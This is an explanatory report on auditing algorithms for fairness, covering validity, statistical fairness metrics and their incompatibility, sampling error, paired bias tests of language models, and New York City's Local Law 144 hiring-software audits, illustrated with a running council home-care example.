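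Checking content validity, whether a measure includes everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else, could have exposed the fault before anyone ran the program, because cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Discriminant validity is about whether a measure unintentionally captures some other concept, and the small share of Black patients among those selected was a warning that this one did. Predictive validity is about whether the scores predict relevant facts that nobody used to build them. These scores did not predict health equally well for both groups. Hypothesis validity is about whether the measure agrees with what researchers already know, such as the large racial disparities in American health. Consequential validity is about the effects of acting on the measurement, which here included sick Black patients missing out on help. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity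 as a matter of degree, so an auditor has to argue for it rather than record a pass or fail.

Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias by training new versions of the program on different targets. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%. The new version was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to test an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Statisticians call the original fault "label bias". *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the case to study which facts about patients such a program should use.

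Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. A council that relies on social workers to catch its software's mistakes may likewise find that they catch few of them.

The home-care software could easily have the same fault. If the supplier trained it to reproduce the hours that clients got in the past, it would give fewer hours to the kind of client who never asked for much. It would still look very accurate when compared with past decisions. The fairness criterion therefore relies on a visit from a therapist who has not seen the software's figure. The therapist's judgement is also a proxy, so two therapists should visit some of the same clients separately to see how far they agree.

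Similar doubts apply to the tools that evaluate AI. Developers often have one language model grade the output of another because human grading is slow and expensive. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this practice using Jacobs and Wallach's framework. The council's auditor might have a model grade ten thousand morning conversations for kindness. To check whether the grades are meaningful, the auditor could have the model grade the same conversations twice, compare the grades with clients' own ratings, and check whether longer replies get higher grades regardless of content. The paper treats validity as dependent on context, so good results on customer-service chats would be poor evidence that the model can recognise kindness to an 83-year-old.

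### AstraZeneca's principles

In November 2020, the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca published principles for ethical data and AI, including fairness, accountability and transparency. It then broke each principle down into more concrete statements in a compliance document, and in late 2021 an outside firm audited the company against the principles. Mökander and Floridi observed the process for 12 months and interviewed 18 people for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, though the paper reports many difficulties.

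One of the statements under fairness begins "We treat people and communities fairly and equitably". This names a claim of sorts but skips the other three steps, since it doesn't say which people it covers, what evidence would count or how unequal a result would have to be to fail. Another commits the company to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", which it could do without ever using such a dataset. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, says the outside auditor wrote the statements, but in Mökander and Floridi's account they come from the company's own document. The company being audited had therefore written both the principles and the statements that translate them.

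The auditors examined the company's governance and, more closely, selected projects. They interviewed managers and developers and read documents, but they did not review code, datasets or the output of any model. One employee objected, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The company had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on its business units to choose the projects. When they asked what data an outside partner had used to train one system, the employee responsible didn't know and had already tried and failed to get access to it.

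The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, even without technical tests, but it prompted useful discussions. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because an audit was coming, and open-ended questions led staff and auditors to discuss what evidence could show that a model was fair. Mökander and Floridi defend this kind of audit as a way to improve future systems without demanding secret data, but they concede that it cannot verify an AI system's effects over time.

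### A standard that hardly anyone could fail

AstraZeneca's statements did not define failure, and a study of DNA software shows what can happen when an official standard omits that definition too. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse samples that may contain DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the sample fits two hypotheses, typically that a suspect contributed to it and that an unknown person did. By March 2025, one leading program, STRmix, had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide, according to its creators.

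American laboratories have to test such software before using it on real cases, and a standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for these tests. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treated the tests as audits and compared five laboratory reports with the standard. All five could pass on a lenient reading but fell short of the standard's aims. Its main aim was to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle reliably, yet no report used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample.

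The wording of the standard makes this possible. Laboratories must "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of miscounting the people in a sample and carry out "sufficient" studies. The standard mentions predetermined specifications but doesn't require laboratories to write any down. In tests by Maryland's state police, false positives reached 1.3% and false negatives 16%. The police concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though their report had not said what they expected. A New York laboratory described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". In all five reports, the accuracy tests used only samples that each came from one person, which are among the easiest to analyse.

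When the Maryland and Palm Beach laboratories tested how well the software distinguished contributors from non-contributors, they also left out the human user by giving the software the true number of contributors to each sample. In a real case nobody knows that number, so an analyst has to estimate it. In one New York test, analysts put it too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples.

The study examined only five of the roughly one hundred reports that may exist. All five came from a voluntary repository and concern STRmix. Three predate the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. Jin and colleagues deliberately chose the most permissive reading of the standard, so they show what it allows, not how accrediting bodies apply it. What it allows is still worrying, because at least one federal court has counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results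 as evidence.

A town council could easily write a criterion of this sort, such as "The council shall consider the effect of the software on disabled clients", and satisfy it by discussing the subject at one meeting. Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who must do what and the minimum they must do. They also want people other than the standard's users to help write it, since users tend to prefer flexibility. Clients should therefore have a say in whether the fairness criterion fails at a gap of one hour or two.

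### Principles or capabilities

The three home-care criteria start from values that the council announced. Wu objects to this approach because an auditor with a fixed set of principles may overlook problems that don't fit any of them. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, add that principles are too vague to look for in software. Fairness metrics are more precise, but there are many, some of them incompatible, and an auditor can pick the most convenient one without ethical reflection.

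One proposal is to start from people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A common example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. An audit that measured only what each person ate would miss this difference.

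Whether a resource gives someone a capability depends on what Sen and Nussbaum's followers call conversion factors. These can be personal (literacy), social (attitudes to women) or environmental (climate). A bicycle, for example, is much more useful to someone in the Netherlands than to someone in a desert. Ratti and Graves therefore want the auditor to ask what a person must already have to benefit from an AI system. In the health-cost case, patients needed access to health care, because past spending was a reasonable guide to illness only for those who could see a doctor when they were ill.

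Ratti and Graves give the example of a program that picks diabetes patients to receive healthy meals at home. Its designers might assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which would exclude people in insecure housing. They might also discard scanned paper records because these are full of errors, and so lose patients from poorer areas. Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit in four stages. Developers document how they built the system, and software flags the passages that bear on conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists then analyse those passages and discuss changes to the design with the developers.

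For the home-care system, a capability criterion might be that clients who want to leave the house once a week can do so. The auditor would ask a random sample of clients and fail the system if, say, one in ten want to go out but can't. This could reveal a problem the fairness criterion would miss. Two clients with the same need might each get eight hours, but one lives on the third floor without a lift, and her carer comes alone and can't get her down the stairs.

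Capabilities don't remove the need for value choices. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and says that governments should guarantee everyone a minimum level of each, but Ratti and Graves admit that the level is unclear, so somebody still has to decide whether going out once a week, for example, is enough. The evidence can also be harder to collect. A client who stays at home may be unable to go out or may prefer not to, and usually only she can say which. Ratti and Graves's procedure relies heavily on developers' documents, which suits a system that nobody uses yet. The software's decisions already affect the council's clients, so the auditor can ask them.

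The council would still need the fairness criterion, because a client could pass the capability test even though the software had cut her hours. She might get out every week only because her daughter has given up a job to take her, and that help might be why the software cut the hours. Comparing hours could reveal the cut, provided the council had decided that a daughter's unpaid work does not reduce her mother's need.

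## Testing for fairness with statistics

To test whether software treats two groups fairly, an auditor has to decide what should be equal between them. That might be the share of applicants who get care, the chance that someone who needs care gets it, or how often an approval is correct. Most people would want all three to be equal, but no realistic software can achieve this when one group needs more care than the other.

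### Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups, A and B, apply to the council for home care. Half of the applicants in group A need it, but only 30% of those in group B do, perhaps because group B's applicants are younger on average. The software uses only the application forms, so it makes mistakes. In both groups it approves 80% of the people who need care and 20% of those who don't.

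| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Need care | 500 | 300 |
| Need care and get approval | 400 | 240 |
| Don't need care but get approval | 100 | 140 |
| All approvals | 500 | 380 |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 80% | 63% |

In the formulas below, D = 1 means that the software approves an application, and Y = 1 means that the applicant needs care. P(D = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the software approves.

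Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

The software approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B, so it fails a test of equal approval rates. Its impact ratio is 38/50, or 0.76, which is also below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Equalised odds, a criterion from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires that people with the same need have the same chance of approval, whatever their group:

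P(D = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 0 and y = 1

When y is 1, the formula compares true positive rates (TPR), the share of people in need whom the software approves. When y is 0, it compares false positive rates (FPR), the share of people not in need whom the software approves. The software passes because its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 20% in both groups.

Predictive parity requires that an approval be equally likely to be correct in both groups:

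P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)

This probability is called the positive predictive value (PPV). It is 80% in group A and 63% in group B, so the software fails.

The three tests also need different evidence. The council's approval records are enough to test for demographic parity. For predictive parity, somebody has to check whether the clients who got care needed it. For equalised odds, somebody also has to assess the people the software refused, and the council may know nothing about them beyond their application forms. An impact ratio is therefore by far the easiest of these measurements to make, whether or not it is the most relevant.

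### Why the definitions conflict

Better programming would not remove this conflict. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p need care. The software correctly approves TPR × p × N of them and wrongly approves FPR × (1 − p) × N. Dividing wrong approvals by correct ones gives the same number as (1 − PPV)/PPV, since both compare the wrong share of approvals with the correct share. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives an equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to show the conflict:

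FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the supplier adjusted the software so that 80% of approvals in group B were correct, as in group A, while still finding 80% of the people in need. Wrong approvals in group B would have to fall from 140 to 60, and the false positive rate from 20% to about 9%. The software would then pass predictive parity and fail equalised odds. It would also approve only 300 people in group B, so the impact ratio would drop to 0.6.

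Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a simpler reason. A group's approval rate equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the share of the group in need. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of p, their approval rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, meaning the software approves people in need at the same rate as everyone else. For example, software that approved 40% of applicants at random would pass both tests.

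Software that never made a mistake would do worse on the impact ratio than the flawed version. It would approve 500 people in group A and 300 in group B, a ratio of 0.6.

Chouldechova was responding to a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that gives American courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both statistical claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the error rates had to differ at any cut-off where the labels were equally reliable for both groups.

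*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Under its conditions, a score must mean the same in both groups. The average score must also be the same in both groups, among people who have the predicted outcome and among people who don't. A method can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people with the outcome. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so the council would face the same conflict if social workers, not the software, scored the applications.

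Some researchers have tried to get around these results, mostly by relaxing the requirements slightly. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small disparities instead of none and found many models that were approximately fair on several supposedly incompatible metrics. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that even approximate fairness requires data close to one of their exceptions, but how close depends on how much disparity is tolerated. When 50% of one group and 30% of another are in need, it is hard to keep the disparities small on all the metrics at once.

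Another way is to apply one condition to the system's scores and the other to its decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) discusses work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that a system can sometimes have scores that mean the same in both groups and still make yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. The equation still applies to the decisions, however, so approvals would remain less reliable in group B. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility* itself adds decision rules that influence how people behave, as the threat of a penalty might. That could matter in criminal justice, but changing the council's approval rule won't affect whether an applicant develops arthritis.

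### Choosing between the metrics

Each metric protects a different interest. Equalised odds suits the applicant, because a man who can't get out of the bath has the same chance of help whatever his group. Predictive parity suits whoever pays, because the council wastes the same share of its approvals in each group. Demographic parity makes most sense when people should share something equally regardless of measured need, or when the auditor suspects the measurements of need are wrong. Chouldechova considers it well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

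The council can use the data to work out how many people each choice would hurt, but not to decide whose hurt matters more, which is why Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". In home care, there is a good case for putting equal true positive rates first, because a wrongful refusal can leave someone unwashed for a week, while a wrongful approval mostly costs money. But that case rests on a judgement about harms, and a councillor who thinks that wasted hours are taken from other clients' care could reasonably disagree.

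The council should see the other metrics too, whichever one it chooses. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that reporting a single metric can hide the trade-off that matters most to the people running a system. The home-care software could reach an impact ratio of 0.8 by approving 20 more people in group B, even if none of them needed care. It could also reach 0.8 by refusing 25 more people in group A, which would help nobody.

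Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of statistical criteria can certify a system as fair. If the two groups' data differ in any way, the system violates some criterion that is not on the list. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem counts every statistical difference between the groups as a violation, and many of those differences would not matter to anyone. Deciding which ones matter is a value judgement.

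### Sampling error

The four-fifths rule comes from American employment guidelines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Researchers now use the figure far outside employment, but its official standing is less secure. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed withdrawing the decades-old guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review.

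Under the rule's own text, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

Suppose the software approves 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another. The impact ratio is exactly 0.8. Another 200 applicants would have produced a somewhat different ratio even if nothing about the software had changed. To estimate how different, statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

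√(1/50 − 1/100 + 1/40 − 1/100) ≈ 0.158

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for the second group to a slight advantage.

Larger groups narrow the interval, but it can still include 0.8. With 500 approvals out of 1,000 in one group and 400 out of 1,000 in the other, the interval shrinks to between 0.73 and 0.88. For groups A and B, where the ratio was 0.76, it runs from 0.69 to 0.84. An auditor could be confident that the software approves group B less often, but not that the underlying ratio is below 0.8.

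Fixed thresholds also raise false alarms. If software treated both groups the same and approved half of each, samples of 100 would still produce a ratio below 0.8 more than one time in ten. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises auditors for comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold, which flags noise in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. He proposes tests that adapt to group size and show the smallest disparity the auditor could have detected. He calls the range below that disparity a "no-power zone", where the data can't show whether a disparity exists.

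An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, shows how to report such results. The agency's analysts use a commercial platform to find candidates for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) studied about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies over five years and reported the impact ratio with a significance test and the size of the group. For jobs in the middle salary range, the agency shortlisted women at 0.786 times the rate of men. This ratio is barely below 0.8, but chance would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand times. The ratio for non-binary candidates was far worse, at 0.295, but it is much less certain because it is based on only 285 records.

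The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. An auditor who compares 20 pairs of groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect one on average. Statistical corrections allow for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. An audit report should state how many comparisons the auditor made, including those that showed no significant difference.

### Paired testing

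A difference in approval rates doesn't show why the software approves one group less often. Paired testing, the method used in civil-rights audit studies, rules out many explanations. If paired applications differ only in a name or some other sign of the applicant's group, and the software's answers consistently differ, that sign must be the cause.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it a real job advertisement and one fictitious candidate, and asked it to answer yes or no to offering a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name.

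Most pairs got the same answer for both names, so they provided no evidence about bias. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the answers favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. If names had no effect, a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, which is also unequal treatment. Gao and colleagues suspect that the change comes from how developers train models after the initial stage, but they did not test this.

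The study closest to the home-care example is *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from a London council's real care records, made a copy of each with the person's gender changed, and had several models summarise both versions. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but those by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women.

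One of Gemma's summaries described a man who had gone into hospital after a fall and been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The matching summary about a woman mentioned "subsequent health complications". Another summary described a man with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. The matching summary described an 84-year-old woman living alone and added, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Rickman found hardly any cases where the models had invented conditions for the men, so Gemma was mostly leaving out information about the women.

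Both models were small and date from 2024. Rickman also measured words rather than hours of care, and a social worker who visits the woman may well notice what the summary omitted. Still, a council that allocates care by need should not want summaries that describe the same need less plainly for women. Because Llama 3 and Gemma differed, an auditor has to test the model that the council uses.

The results of paired tests can depend heavily on how the auditor indicates the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They indicated race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Changing the type of cue affected the answers more than changing the race, and in some cases different cues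 pointed to bias in opposite directions. An auditor who tested the home-care software only by changing names might find no difference between "Mrs Begum" and "Mrs Baker" and miss a penalty for applications in non-standard English.

The result can also depend on which of a model's outputs the auditor examines. Gao and colleagues found that most of the newer models slightly favoured women when choosing whom to interview. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions for different genders and ethnic groups. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. Part of this gap came from wording, because the researchers had called the men "technical" or "decisive" and the women "understanding" or "empathetic". When they gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name,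 title and pronouns alone still raised the estimate in some models. The jobs the models recommended for men tilted only slightly towards management. A home-care auditor should check the hours awarded as well as the approvals.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. If the software changes its decision on 9% of applications when the auditor resubmits them unchanged, then a 9% change after altering only the names is no evidence of bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend measuring this noise first and using several names for each group, so that one unusual name can't distort the result. They asked 17 models, in 24 configurations, how to treat patients in pain, changing only the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study remained significant after correction.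 The choice of configuration mattered much more. Depending on the configuration, the same patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

A null result like this can be quite weak evidence. The smaller of their two studies could not have ruled out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. Auditors can check what a test is able to detect by deliberately adding a known bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which audited five models on hiring, lending and medical triage. Their method reliably detected large artificial disparities, but not ones as small as those researchers were debating. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction, and being listed first gave a candidate an advantage about as large as any demographic difference they measured.

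Vohra and Ravikiran also found that when several applications were identical except for the names, the models described the request as a check for bias 89% of the time without being prompted to. When the researchers mixed stronger and weaker applications, this fell to 2%. An auditor who wants to know how the home-care software treats real applicants should therefore make the test applications as varied as real ones.

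### What the statistics leave open

Equalised odds and predictive parity both depend on the records of who needs care. Suppose that half of group B's applicants actually need care, as in group A, but they tend to play down their difficulties and the assessors missed 200 of them. The software approves 240 of the 300 people with recorded needs. If it approves the other 200 at the same rate as people who don't need care, it approves 40 of them. In total, it approves 280 of the 500 people in need, or 56%, compared with 80% in group A. An auditor who relied on the records would still report that the software fully satisfies equalised odds.

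The health-cost program roughly passed its calibration test for the same reason. Sariola and colleagues found another example in data from an experiment on age discrimination in hiring, which *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) summarises. After they equalised the groups' recorded success rates, their classifiers looked fair on conventional metrics. When the researchers corrected the biased labels, a disparity of 10 percentage points appeared.

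Some groups are too small for any of these tests. The council might have 11 deaf clients who live alone, and an impact ratio for 11 people would mean almost nothing. But an auditor could visit all 11 in a week and ask whether they have been able to use the chat assistant or ring anyone about their hours.

Equal overall results can also hide unequal treatment. The software might subtract two hours from women who live with a husband and add two for women who live alone. If there were equal numbers of each, women's average hours would not change, and a comparison with men would not reveal the difference in treatment. In Barcelona, men and women had almost identical results overall, yet women did worse in the middle salary range and between the ages of 46 and 55. People aged 55 and over did not appear in the records at all, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell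 could find that only by comparing the records with outside statistics. She also had no data on candidates' qualifications, so she could not tell how much of the gaps they might explain.

Ferrara proposes looking for such hidden differences in how the software reaches its decisions. The auditor calculates how much each fact on the form contributed to each decision, then trains a second program to predict the applicant's group from those contributions. If it predicts better than chance, the software is treating the groups differently, even if their results are equal. In the home-care example, the second program might succeed only because group B is younger and age affects need, so someone would still have to judge whether that difference is legitimate.

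Finally, a comparison between groups can't show whether the council should use the software at all. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful because it violated the right to private life. Equal error rates would not have resolved that objection. In the home-care example, the software refuses care to 160 people who need it and still passes equalised odds, because its error rates are the same for both groups.

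Statistical tests are incomplete, but they can find patterns that no individual could see. An applicant whom the software refuses knows only her own case, so she can't tell whether a man with the same difficulties would have got help. Neither can a manager who reviews one file at a time. A recruiter using GPT-3.5-turbo would hardly have noticed a bias that changed the choice in about two of every hundred pairs, and a social worker wouldn't have seen anything odd in a single summary that mentioned a woman's "health complications".

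## What New York's compulsory bias audits showed

New York City was the first place in the world to make employers test commercial hiring software for bias and publish the results. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires a yearly "bias audit" that measures bias with the impact ratio. It is the fullest test so far of a compulsory fairness metric, and the results are poor. Few employers have published an audit, most audits leave out applicants with no recorded race or sex, and the city did little to check compliance in the law's first two years.

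### A published number with no pass mark

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must put a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

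The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If the software selects applicants, the auditor calculates impact ratios from each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor uses each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, which produces 23 ratios in the department's first sample audit. The summary must also give the number of people who were left out of the calculations because their sex or race is unknown.

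The law sets no minimum impact ratio. Another of the department's sample audits concerns software that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. An employer could publish those results and keep using the software. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

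The law relies on publicity instead of limits on bias, as Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work*. It was meant to show applicants which employers used biased software, and to lead employers to press vendors for fairer products. But applicants who dislike what they read have few options, because the law does not require employers to offer another selection process. The notice only has to explain how to request one if one is available.

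### What the audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The team found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one position.

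In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. An audit with 23 ratios and some very small groups will often have a low one by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't show that half the tools discriminate. In the department's first sample audit, 7 of 17 Native American women are selected and their ratio is 0.79, but one more selection would make it 0.90. Gerchick and colleagues looked at which groups had the low ratios. In 41% of the cases, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

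The data behind the ratios were a bigger problem. Auditors must normally use records of real applicants, but they may use "test data" if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. The department has set no standards for test data because it wanted to allow "flexibility". About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so ratios based on them don't measure whether the software is biased. Other test data gave every group the same selection rate.

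Audits based on real records could also mislead. An employer may legally rely on an audit that pools data from many employers, even if they were filling different kinds of jobs, provided it has contributed some data of its own or has never used the tool before. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by companies as different as JetBlue and Pfizer, and they often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report. Someone applying to an airline might therefore be reading results mostly about people who applied to a drug company.

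The median is also the wrong cutoff for auditing software that scores applicants. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants take a test and 50 from each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are white, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33. The law doesn't require anyone to calculate this second ratio, even though the interview decision is what affects applicants.

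The impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio that did. Auditors had combined their data in different ways or disagreed about which groups were large enough to serve as the comparison group.

One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit apparently didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor passed tools even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

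### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data. The law requires employers to publish the number of applicants with missing data, but not to say how including them might change the result.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they might change it. Let n be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, s the number of these whom the software selected, x the number of applicants whose group is unknown, and r the selection rate of the most selected group. In the worst case for the group, all the unknown applicants belong to it and the software selected none of them. In the best case, they all belong to it and the software selected every one. The impact ratio must therefore lie between these bounds:

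s/(n + x) ÷ r ≤ impact ratio ≤ (s + x)/(n + x) ÷ r

Suppose the software selected 40 of 100 known members of a group, and the highest selection rate for any group is 0.5. The published impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If another 50 applicants whose group is unknown all belonged to this one, its selection rate could be as low as 40/150, or 0.27, if none of them were selected, and as high as 90/150, or 0.6, if all of them were. The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, so the group could be at a severe disadvantage or be selected more often than any other.

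The same method casts doubt on the department's first sample audit, which leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. The audit gives a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, but in the extreme cases it could be as low as 0.51 or as high as 1.27.

Across the published audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues caution that the bounds are only illustrative, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. So they tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the example made up half the known applicants, it would get 25 of the 50 unknown ones, and the range would narrow to between 0.64 and 1.04. On this assumption, 28% of the lower bounds across the audits were below 0.8. The researchers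 doubted this assumption too, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

Both percentages cover ratios that could be below 0.8, including some that already were, so neither is an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths rule. They show that a published ratio of 0.85 often isn't enough to rule out a serious disparity, which a reader couldn't tell from the ratio alone.

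Employers could narrow the range because they know whether the software selected each applicant, even though they may not know the applicant's race. If it selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants, the worst case is that the 30 it rejected all belong to the group and the 20 it selected do not. If the highest rate stays at 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.62 and 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report selection rates for applicants of unknown group, and the law could easily require it.

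A town council would have the same problem with its home-care software if many applicants left the ethnicity question blank. Its auditor could phone a random sample of those applicants, explain why the question matters and ask it again. Even 50 answers would give some idea of which groups had skipped the question.

### Employers who published nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined the law from a job applicant's perspective. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of hiring software. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

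The study can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers software only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, and people outside a company can't see how much weight it gives the software. Under the department's narrow definition, the employer must rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 45% therefore doesn't need an audit, but one that buys the same product and reverses those weights does.

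Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, but it may also not use such software, have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden the report somewhere on its website. When researchers and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old, so the rates may differ elsewhere and have probably changed. More searching would still not show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many were required to publish an audit.

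The employers who publish may also be the ones with good results. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick's later figure of 53% is compatible with this because it counts audits with at least one low ratio. Yet people in the auditing business told Wright and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the software.

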